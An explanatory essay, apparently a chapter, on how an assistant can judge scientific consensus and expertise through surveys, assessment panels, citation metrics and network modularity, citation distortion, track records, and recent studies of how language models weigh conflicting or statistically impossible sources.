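Surveys count people directly, but it is hard to decide whom to ask. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmermann asked thousands of earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82% said yes. Among those who specialised in climate science and had recently published mostly on climate, 75 of 77, or 97%, said yes. This second group is far more relevant but very small. *24 errors*, a longer reply by Cook and colleagues to Tol, points out that two other studies reached 97% by different methods. That match is a good sign, because a flaw in rating abstracts would not also distort a questionnaire. The reply also cites repeated surveys in which agreement among scientists rose steadily from 1996 to 2009, and a study that found the same trend in citations.

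Most subjects have no such surveys. The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues have tried to make them practical to run regularly. In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists at those institutions a single question, which took about ten seconds to answer. It asked how far they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied. The scientists came from many fields and most were not virologists, so a poll like this mainly measures whether a claim has convinced scientists in general. That is still useful because, by Coady's reasoning, chemists may be decent judges of virologists.

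Assessment panels work differently, because their members discuss the evidence before they report. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists review the literature and agree on statements, each with a level of confidence. In 2013 the panel concluded that human influence was "extremely likely", meaning at least 95% probable, to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. This is more precise than the 97% figure, which is a share of abstracts and doesn't measure how sure anyone is. But the scientists on a panel can't count as hundreds of separate votes, since they wrote the report together. The report's value comes from the arguments they had while preparing it. *The Value of Independence Between Experts*, a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken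 hypothesis.

An assistant that cites any of these studies should say what the researchers counted. It can write "nearly all climate specialists who answered a survey" or "nearly all abstracts that took a position", which are true and hardly longer than "97% of scientists".

### Meters that count papers automatically

Consensus, a search engine for research papers, does a small version of the abstract study. When a user asks a yes-or-no question, a language model sorts the top search results by the answer they appear to support, and a meter shows the percentage for each answer.

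This is quick, but it has all the problems of the climate studies without the months of checking. The sample depends on the search ranking. The software needs a rule for papers that don't answer the question, and a simple count ignores whether several papers describe the same patients. Suppose the parent asks whether stem cells help with autism, and the search finds eight small, favourable trials with no comparison group and two controlled trials that found no benefit. A simple count would give 80% for yes, but most specialists would trust the two controlled trials more. The percentage describes the papers that the search found, and a user could easily mistake it for the share of experts who agree or the probability that the treatment works.

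### When the majority misleads

A competent majority most often goes wrong because its members rely on the same evidence. In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause, and many doctors concluded that hormones protected the heart. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more heart disease among women taking a combination of two hormones than among those taking a placebo. Women who chose hormones in the earlier studies tended to be healthier and better off already. Those studies had different authors and patients but relied on the same method. An assistant that finds twenty studies in agreement should check whether they could all share a flaw.

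Young fields may have few experts, and they are seldom a random selection. People who make a career of studying stem cells as a treatment for autism probably thought the idea was promising before they began. Goldman warned that a research community might habitually exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. Asking child neurologists as well would reduce this bias, but they know less about stem cells. Neither group is obviously the right one to count, so an assistant does better to report what each thinks.

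Pressure to conform can make agreement look stronger than it is. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modelled scientists who share data within their own speciality but can tell outsiders only their conclusions. The reliability of a rule such as "believe the majority of experts" depended on how often people passed on the wrong message and how much the specialities mixed.

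Sensible people can follow each other into a mistake even without any pressure to agree. Coady drew on economists' work on information cascades. Two doctors prescribe a new drug. A third has weak evidence against it but reasons that two colleagues probably know better, and prescribes it too. A fourth now sees three doctors in favour, although the third has added no evidence for the drug. An anonymous survey, which would help if doctors were hiding their doubts for fear of their colleagues, would not help much here because by then the third doctor may sincerely believe that the drug works.

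## Citation counts and citation networks as measures of standing

Polls give every expert one vote, whether they lead the field or wrote a single paper on it ten years ago. Citations are one way to weight these votes. Anderson's ranking already depends on citations near the top, where it places scientists whose findings other researchers build on. Software can also count citations without understanding the subject.

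A citation shows only that one author mentioned another's work. The author may have relied on it, needed some background, hoped to please a reviewer or thought it was wrong. Open criticism is rare. For *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (2023), Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues read 2,426 citations in papers about masks and COVID-19 and classified only 32 (1.3%) as advice to disregard all or part of the cited work. Earlier estimates ranged from 2% to 15%. A high count therefore usually means that researchers found a paper useful, but the few citations that object to it may matter more than the rest.

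### Counts, the h-index and PageRank

A paper's citation count is the number of other works that cite it. A person's total can depend on one famous paper, so in 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, the largest number h such that h of the person's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The index can only rise with time, which favours older researchers, and it is higher in fields where people publish a lot.

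Both measures treat all citations as equal. PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 as a way to rank web pages, gives more weight to a link from a page that is itself well linked. Applied to papers, the score of paper A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + PR(T₂)/C(T₂) + …]

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the papers that cite A, C(T₁) is the number of references in T₁, and d is usually 0.85. Each paper starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its own score, split equally among the papers it cites.

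Suppose two obscure case reports each cite one review, the review cites one trial, and there are no other citations. The scores are:

- each case report: 0.15
- the review: 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405
- the trial: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.494

The trial ranks higher with one citation than the review does with two, and it would fall behind only if at least seven case reports cited the review. This makes sense if the review selected the trial carefully. If not, the formula amplifies the mistake.

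### Ranking the sides of a dispute

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, used publication and citation figures from Google Scholar to compare two groups totalling 1,372 climate researchers. The convinced group had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 report on climate science or signed statements supporting its conclusions, while the unconvinced group had signed sceptical statements. About 97% of the leading researchers were convinced, as were all but one of the top fifty.

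Critics said dividing researchers into two groups was too crude for such a complicated subject. Anderegg and colleagues answered that only three people had turned up in both groups, two of them by mistake. Others objected to counting IPCC authors as convinced without asking them. But only one of the 619 contributors had signed a sceptical statement, while 117 had signed a supportive one, and the results were similar without the IPCC list. Some critics wanted to count only specialists in detecting the human influence on climate. That would have shrunk the convinced group a lot, but it would have left almost nobody in the unconvinced group.

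The hardest objection to answer is that journals might suppress sceptical papers, which would lower the sceptics' scores whatever the quality of their work. Anderegg and colleagues replied that Google Scholar covers journals open to sceptics, and that 30% of a sample of the unconvinced had no documented PhD in a natural science, against an estimated 5% of publishing climate scientists. This makes suppression a less likely explanation but can't exclude it. A simpler problem is that the leader of a group of a thousand has more colleagues who might cite them than the leader of a group of thirty. Citation scores therefore partly reflect the size of each group, and shouldn't count as evidence separate from the headcount.

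Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles, although the gap was only 1% in mainstream outlets. Among the 224 people from each group whose research they compared, however, the scientists had 17 times the citation authority, based on citations by some 50,000 other climate researchers.

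According to the study's *Addendum*, the 386 scientists were the most cited in climate research. They were therefore bound to rank higher in a comparison of citations, which makes the 17-fold figure less impressive than it sounds. The media result is more useful to an assistant that searches the web, because it shows that someone can appear online very often without having much influence on research.

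Both studies also caused problems over the naming of scientists. Some critics called Anderegg's study a blacklist, though it named nobody. About two weeks after Petersen's study was published, an *Author Correction* (2019) removed individuals' names from its charts. An assistant can usually describe the standing of each position without ranking named scientists by the side they take.

### Reading agreement from the shape of a network

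In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to detect consensus without asking anyone's opinion. They reasoned that while scientists disagree about a question, each camp mostly cites its own members, and that these camps dissolve as people come to agree.

To measure this they used modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share that would do so if each paper kept its number of links but made them at random. In the notation of Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, it is

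Q = (1/2W) × Σ [w_ij − (k_i × k_j)/2W]

where w_ij is the strength of the link between papers i and j, k_i is the total strength of paper i's links, and W is the total for the network. The sum covers every ordered pair of papers in the same group, including each paper paired with itself.

If two camps have three papers each, every paper is linked to the other two in its camp, and one link joins the camps, then six of the seven links (86%) are internal. The share expected by chance is 50%, so Q, the difference, is 0.36. With three links between the camps, six of nine links (67%) are internal and Q falls to 0.17.

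Shwed and Bearman tracked this score over time, adjusting it for the number of papers. They looked at settled questions, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer, and disputed ones, such as whether mobile phones do. In a later reply to critics, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they described three patterns. Climate research followed a "spiral", in which scientists quickly answered one question and moved on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", with scientists repeatedly returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

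The method shows whether researchers agree, but not what they agree on. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, jimi adams and Ryan Light (2015) applied it to 19,430 publications and found that modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. They still had to read the most cited papers to learn that researchers agreed on finding "no differences" between the children of same-sex couples and other children. In 2013, a Supreme Court justice had said that sociologists disagreed considerably on this question.

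In *Detecting communities through network data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected that the groups might be specialities instead of camps, since people who don't cite each other may work on different things. They also showed that marking a small share of citations as hostile could change the groups. Shwed and Bearman replied that deciding which citations are hostile takes expert judgement, which their method was meant to avoid.

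Groups in a citation network don't seem to be a reliable sign of disagreement. Beers and colleagues found that scientists' citations in mask research formed three clusters, on the physics of materials, epidemiology and public health, and that most papers in all three suggested masks work. Popular articles and websites cited much of the same research, but their citations formed one cluster for masks and one against. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* reports that modularity, a score for how strongly a network divides into groups, rose over two decades in HIV research as research communities grew apart. Nakajima and colleagues found that it can fall when separate communities merge into a new field, as happened in superstring theory in the 1980s. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* warns that even a random network can appear to have groups if software searches for the division with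 the highest score. An assistant could use a falling score as a reason to look for a consensus, but it shouldn't report one on that basis alone.

### How a weak claim became an accepted one

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages muscles. At least 200 papers have said that β amyloid, a protein known for harming the brain in Alzheimer's disease, probably or certainly builds up in patients' muscle fibres too. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced this belief through 242 papers and the 675 citations between them.

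Only ten of these papers contained the relevant data. Four reported the protein or related molecules in the muscle fibres, but all four came from one laboratory, two probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave the number of affected fibres. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers and reported that the molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

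The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence, and the six critical ones received 6%. Researchers ignored the critical papers rather than refuting them. The laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers, though it cited other data on β amyloid 104 times.

Some authors cited unwelcome evidence but changed its meaning. One paper had found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as support. Other authors presented a guess as fact. An early paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea were to papers that didn't address timing.

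Reviews did the most to spread the belief. By 2007 the literature contained 220,553 chains of supporting citations from paper to paper, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. The reviews contained no new data. Like the review in the PageRank example, they concentrated attention on the few papers they cited.

Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities" under the same kind of calculation that search engines use. The distortions in the real network also appeared in eight of nine successful grant proposals that Greenberg obtained.

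Greenberg did not test the claim, which might be true. But the field had not become confident in it by weighing the evidence. An assistant that ranked these papers by citations would have recommended the four weak ones. Shwed and Bearman's method might have suggested a consensus, since the critics were cited too rarely to show up as a separate group.

Papers that found harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined reviews of whether people with heart disease benefit from changing the fat in their diet, and found that the reviewers seemed to disagree because they had cited different studies. An assistant that finds two conflicting reviews can start by comparing their reference lists.

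### Retracted papers and traded citations

Citations of a paper remain in the record after a journal retracts it. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* examines the case of a 2012 *Nature* paper about how cells die, which was retracted in 2014 after several groups failed to reproduce its findings. More than a year later, a senior author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. Two papers by other researchers then suggested that the original results might be right. An assistant should discount citations of a retracted paper and say why it was retracted, but a retraction doesn't prove that the paper's claims are false.

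Researchers also inflate their scores deliberately. Reviewers can press authors to cite the reviewer's own work, and groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. These practices can easily raise an h-index. Someone with ten papers cited nine times each has an h-index of 9, and one new article that cites all ten raises it to 10. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes a test for researchers who receive many citations from a single paper unusually often. The test is meant to identify people for closer review, and it works less well for authors with common names because the software confuses them with each other.

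### Software that labels citations

One remedy is to label each citation by whether it supports the cited work. The service scite uses machine learning to sort citations into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning. Brody explains that scite's "Scite index" is the number of supporting citations divided by the total number of supporting and contrasting ones.

Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, compared scite's labels with their own reading of systematic reviews that had cited retracted papers. When scite called a citation supporting, it was usually right, but it missed many supporting and contrasting citations, labelling them as mentions. On a scale that combines wrong labels and missed citations, where 1 is perfect, its scores ranged from 0 to 0.58. Reviews that cite retracted papers are an unusual sample, so scite may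 do better on ordinary ones.

Missed labels can distort the index. Suppose 40 citations support a paper and 10 dispute it, for an index of 0.80. If the software finds half of the supporting citations but only a fifth of the disputing ones, it reports 20/22, or 0.91. Today's language models may well read citing sentences more accurately than scite did in 2023, but an assistant should still quote the disputing sentences and not just give a score.

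### What an assistant could compute

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free databases of scholarly papers and the citations between them. An assistant can use either one to compare a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same field and year, calculate an h-index or a PageRank score, and see whether one group wrote most of the influential work. The assistant must clean the data first. Nakajima and colleagues, who used OpenAlex, had to merge duplicate records because the same paper often appears once as a preprint and again as a journal article.

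An assistant could do more good by repeating Greenberg's method of taking a single claim, following the citations back to the papers that contain data, and checking whether those papers support what later authors wrote. It could also search for relevant data that hardly anyone cites. Greenberg's software could find the influential papers, but a person had to read them to see which had evidence. A language model can now do much of that reading. For the parent asking about stem cells, it might find that twelve favourable articles all depend on two small trials without a comparison group, which is more informative than the articles' combined citation count.

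Such scores are a poor guide to an author's honesty and to new work, which has had no time to collect citations. Models already tend to recommend highly cited papers, so ranking search results by citations as well could make neglected evidence even harder to find. A low score also doesn't show whether researchers had good reason to ignore a paper, and finding out requires reading the papers. Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper because they had good reasons to distrust his results, while myositis researchers ignored six papers that they should have discussed.

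## The case for judging the evidence and the track record

The evidence in a neglected paper determines whether it deserves its neglect, so people who take the third view think an assistant should ask how well the evidence supports a claim before asking who made it. They also think an assistant should judge experts mainly by how often they have been right.

An assistant should judge the evidence partly because it can read the papers. Hardwig's layperson has to defer because the alternative is years of training, but a language model can go through fifty trials in minutes and note which had a comparison group. Reputation also lags behind merit. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed stress and acid, and antibiotics became a standard treatment only in the 1990s. Marshall and Warren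 won a Nobel Prize in 2005. An assistant that went by rank or by majority would have given patients the wrong answer for about a decade. But an assistant that backed Marshall and Warren early on would also have needed to recognize that Linus Pauling, who had better credentials, was wrong about vitamin C and cancer.

### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. It does so directly if the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. It does so indirectly if the listener can't judge the premises but can tell from the way a speaker argues that the speaker probably knows more than the opponent.

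Suppose a clinic reports that 30 autistic children had better social skills six months after a stem cell treatment. A statistician replies that many children improve over six months anyway, and that the clinic had no untreated children to compare them with. A parent who follows this argument has a direct justification for doubting the clinic. But if the clinic answers that the cells reduce inflammation in the brain, the parent can't tell whether that is true. Goldman called such statements esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true, and called statements that an outsider can check exoteric. When the premises are esoteric, the parent can only look for indirect signs, such as an objection that one side never answered.

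A claim about brain inflammation may be too specialized for the parent to assess, but not for a language model trained on immunology research. If the model can judge the premises, it doesn't have to guess who knows more from the speakers' manner.

### Levy's case against trying

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that philosophers should stop trying to solve that problem. Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones and that people already use them, but applying them to a long-running dispute takes expertise that a novice lacks.

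Agreement among experts means more if they are suitably independent. But scientists rely on each other constantly, and the right amount of deference differs from field to field. When climate sceptics attribute the consensus to groupthink, only someone who knows the field well can judge whether they are right. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since the sceptics could cite Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The sceptics also accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and a novice cannot tell whose judgement money distorts more.

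Levy compares the novice to Ballantyne's trespassers. A physicist who settles a question in virology by examining the evidence alone is unreliable, despite years of scientific training. A novice who decides which of two virologists is right knows even less, so the novice's verdict deserves at least as much doubt.

In Levy's view, people are really extending the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the scientists who work there. A climate sceptic does the same with other institutions, and may check credentials just as carefully. The CDC's page on autism raises the same problem. A parent could learn from a news report that the agency had passed over the main finding of the Danish study, but only a parent who already trusted its source would believe the report.

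Levy would therefore rather change people's surroundings than their reasoning, for instance by making genuine experts easier to find than charlatans. Trade associations and regulation helped to solve a similar problem for buyers when they began dealing with strangers. An assistant with many users could make genuine experts easier to find, or harder.

Levy's argument seems right about old disputes but weaker elsewhere. Levy says that if a criterion could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. But new clinics open all the time, and the first person to look up who owns one learns something. Levy also assumes that the person choosing lacks the experts' skills and evidence, but concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out. An assistant that can follow the immunology isn't trespassing on the experts' field, but if it only sounds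 as though it can, it is trespassing on behalf of everyone who asks.

### Track records

Track records offer a way to choose an expert without judging the science. Goldman pointed out that laypeople can sometimes check a statement later even if they couldn't assess it when the expert made it. For example, they can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. Similarly, someone who has no idea why an air conditioner broke can feel whether the repair worked.

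Many successes are harder to see than this. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, we know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing how often mechanics recommend new pads wouldn't tell us, because their customers drive differently. In public disputes, experts may not even agree on what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and over 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, yet others find that total deaths tend to fall in recessions. Nobody can score an economist's prediction that the recession would increase deaths until someone reconciles these findings.

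Huang, in *Track Records*, describes two general difficulties. One is access, since scientists publish only a fraction of what they believe and laypeople rarely look up even that. The other is assessment, because a layperson shown a chemist's past beliefs couldn't tell which were true. An assistant can help with access by searching old papers and interviews for dated predictions. It can assess the predictions that events have settled, but assessing the rest depends on whether it can judge the subject. Even a complete record could mislead, because the best scientists may choose the hardest problems and so be wrong more often.

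The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts by asking them for predictions that events would clearly settle. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to do worse than the others. In a later tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock and colleagues found volunteers, many of them amateurs, who stayed among the best forecasters from one year to the next. A long record of scored predictions is therefore a better guide to political forecasters than fame. Tetlock's results apply less to fields such as surgery or weather forecasting, where experts soon find out whether they were right.

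Short records are much less useful. If 100 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right by luck. Huang used a computer simulation to study how such luck can affect a scientific community. The simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, everyone tosses the coin once and updates their estimate, some more carefully than others. They can all see how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far, and they mix their own estimate with those of the best predictors.

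Even with perfect track records, these communities ended up with less accurate beliefs than communities in which everyone worked alone. Some scientists did well at first by luck, and the others moved towards their estimates. After that, everyone believed nearly the same thing, so the records could no longer show who was better. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who believes 70% and someone who believes 72% will score almost equally well. The scientists' reputations also became a worse guide to who was right, which is a problem for outsiders who rely on those reputations.

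Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone. Having half of them pick at random whom to listen to helped less. Huang mentions a similar model with more hopeful results, in which people learn only slowly whom to consult. Real science is also far more complicated than tossing a coin. Still, an assistant that recommends an economist to millions of people after three good forecasts could cause the same kind of rush. The assistant should say how long the record is, because being right on 160 of 200 predictions is much better evidence than being right on four of five.

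### Valid and impossible statistics

An assistant that can judge content should give less weight to a source whose numbers can't be right. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this on six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. In more than a million trials, models read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst on the team and a third party gave figures that usually conflicted. The model then gave a single estimate. The chats were about the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or how common a disease is in a county.

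Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst supported a figure. In some versions, the analyst only stated it. In others, the analyst described a sensible method with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible statistics. Other versions used technical jargon that didn't fit the task.

In the chats about customers, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and estimated that 75% of customers stayed. The valid version gave a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gave 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the usual margin of error is

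1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either way. The analyst reported 0.03 points, which would take about eight million accounts.

The other two flaws were harder to spot. The advertising analyst had compared two groups of seven regions and reported a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least this strong by chance, of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the p-value couldn't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease chats, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that were too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

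To measure how far a model relied on the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used the index

(estimate − consensus) / (source − consensus)

where "source" is the analyst's figure and "consensus" is the average of the other figures. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In one trial the consensus was about 82% and the analyst said 49%, again with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway, and settled on 52–55%. An estimate of 53% gives

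(53 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −29 / −33 ≈ 0.88

so the model had moved 88% of the way towards a figure whose support it had just questioned.

The models often caught these flaws when they saw only the analyst's claim and were told to review it. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. None identified the flaw in the p-value in more than 23% of cases. These figures count only reviews that named the actual flaw, because the models also criticised every valid claim.

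In the chats, the models mostly failed to use this ability. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the models relied on the analyst much more if the analyst described a sensible method, and more still if the analyst added valid statistics. Impossible statistics increased reliance about 74% as much as valid ones did. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for an analyst who gave only a figure. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by just 0.02, although Goldman considered interests one of the easier things for a novice to use.

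The 74% averages three quite different results. In the customer chats, an impossible interval gave the analyst almost exactly as much influence over Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as no statistics, and valid statistics gave the analyst clearly more. Those models in effect ignored the interval, which is close to the right response, though an analyst who reports an impossible number arguably deserves less trust than one who reports none. In the advertising chats, most models couldn't have discounted the p-value because they didn't recognise the flaw even in isolation. The disease chats are the most worrying because five models could usually explain why the correlation was impossible, yet the analyst had more influence with it than with the valid one.

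Instructions didn't reliably fix this. Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact kinds of error to look for, and concluded that it produced general scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their figures are a little more encouraging than that for two of the models:

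| Model | Impossible statistics: index before → after checklist | Valid statistics: index before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The checklist made Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 more sceptical of both, but much more so of the impossible statistics. It made Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think more trusting of both. Even the good results came from a checklist written by people who already knew what the errors were.

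Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. They trained simple classifiers on one subject and tested them on another, with scores where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers could detect from the activity during a chat whether the analyst had described a suitable method (0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo), but not whether the statistics were valid (0.52 and 0.56). When the models were given the claim alone, classifiers could also detect validity (0.87 and 0.88). These models seem to respond to the style of good analysis when combining sources and do little to check the numbers, although a different classifier might have found a signal that these missed.

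Newer models may do better, and real searches don't always return four neat sources. But the results suggest that a model should review each source separately before comparing them. Because models also criticise valid claims when asked for a review, the review should consist of specific calculations, such as recomputing the interval from the sample size.

### Judging the quality of research

Most weak research contains no impossible numbers, so an assistant also has to recognise good work more generally. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested this with H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend biomedical papers. Models read abstracts and tried to tell papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers that none had. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5 was right 68.5% of the time, compared with the 53%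 it would have scored by calling every paper recommended. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 84% after further training on 7,625 papers with known answers.

Models did much worse at finer distinctions. Asked whether an expert had rated a paper good, very good or exceptional, the best model was right 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This may understate what models can do, because only one expert had rated each paper and abstracts leave out most of the details that make a study strong or weak. The trained GPT-4o-mini's recommendations did correlate with how often other researchers cited the papers, at 0.63. It may partly have learned which topics attract attention, though the experts' choices followed citations even more closely.

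A similar doubt applies to *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), in which models generally scored higher at judging papers when they could look up publication data. The benchmark's correct answers also came from publication data, so the higher scores don't show that the models got better at judging the papers' content.

*LigBench* (2026) compared a model's judgments with those of PhD-level AI researchers on research ideas that nobody had tried yet, so there were no citations to go by. The model and the researchers agreed on which idea was better overall in 71% of 100 pairs, and on which would contribute more in 79%.

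*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports worse results with proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers felt confident. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

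With so few pairs, a model that guesses will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance, so skill at those tests doesn't seem to carry over to judging proposals. It is less clear that the researchers were right and the models wrong, because the researchers' estimated agreement with each other before discussion and filtering was only 53%, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that the test provided too few resources for a considered opinion.

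Models look far better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose experiments, a separate program ran them, and the models used the results to choose the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same score. But choosing experiments is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper, and the models could correct themselves after each result, whereas an assistant reading about stem cell trials gets no such feedback.

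An assistant therefore has better grounds for pointing out a definite flaw in a study than for giving an overall opinion of its quality. Telling the parent that a trial had no comparison group is useful even if the assistant has poor taste in research. If it finds that most specialists disagree with its reading of the evidence, it should report both views and explain why they differ.

### Proofs that a computer can check

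In mathematics, a claim can sometimes be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step is missing, the program rejects the proof, whether a famous professor or an unknown student wrote it.

Judging the evidence directly can settle questions that expert judgement cannot fully settle. In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, and a computer finished checking it in 2014.

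Automatic checking may also help explain why models are so much better at mathematics than at judging proposals, because developers can train them on problems whose answers a program can mark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

A proof checker reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. It confirms that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the author's description of it in English, because a mistake in a definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

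A program can check parts of a paper on stem cells for autistic children. It can recalculate the percentages and p-values from the reported numbers, and compare the outcomes in the paper with those the researchers said they would measure when they registered the trial. If something doesn't match, the assistant can show the parent both versions side by side. No program can check whether the stem cells help, because that depends on what happens to the children.

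## The case for presenting the disagreement and leaving the verdict to the user

When nobody can yet show whether a treatment works, an assistant could describe who thinks what and why, and let the parent decide. People who hold this fourth view still want the assistant to read the trials, but not to give a verdict on them.

One argument for leaving the verdict to users is that a single assistant advises so many of them. Suppose 1,000 parents each ask a different doctor, and each doctor has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 parents will get bad advice, but when parents compare notes they will hear conflicting answers, and some will look further. If all 1,000 ask one assistant that is just as reliable, there is a 10% chance that they all get the same bad advice. The average number of parents who get bad advice is the same, but now they have no conflicting answers to alert them to the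 mistake. An assistant that reports the range of expert opinion gives them some warning that the advice could be wrong.

People also have a right to weigh expert advice for themselves, especially when the question isn't purely technical. A family deciding about stem cell treatment has to consider its savings, its tolerance for risk and what it would count as an improvement. Similarly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. An assistant therefore has good reason not to tell the family what to value, but it can still say that a trial had no comparison group.

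### Advisers and authorities

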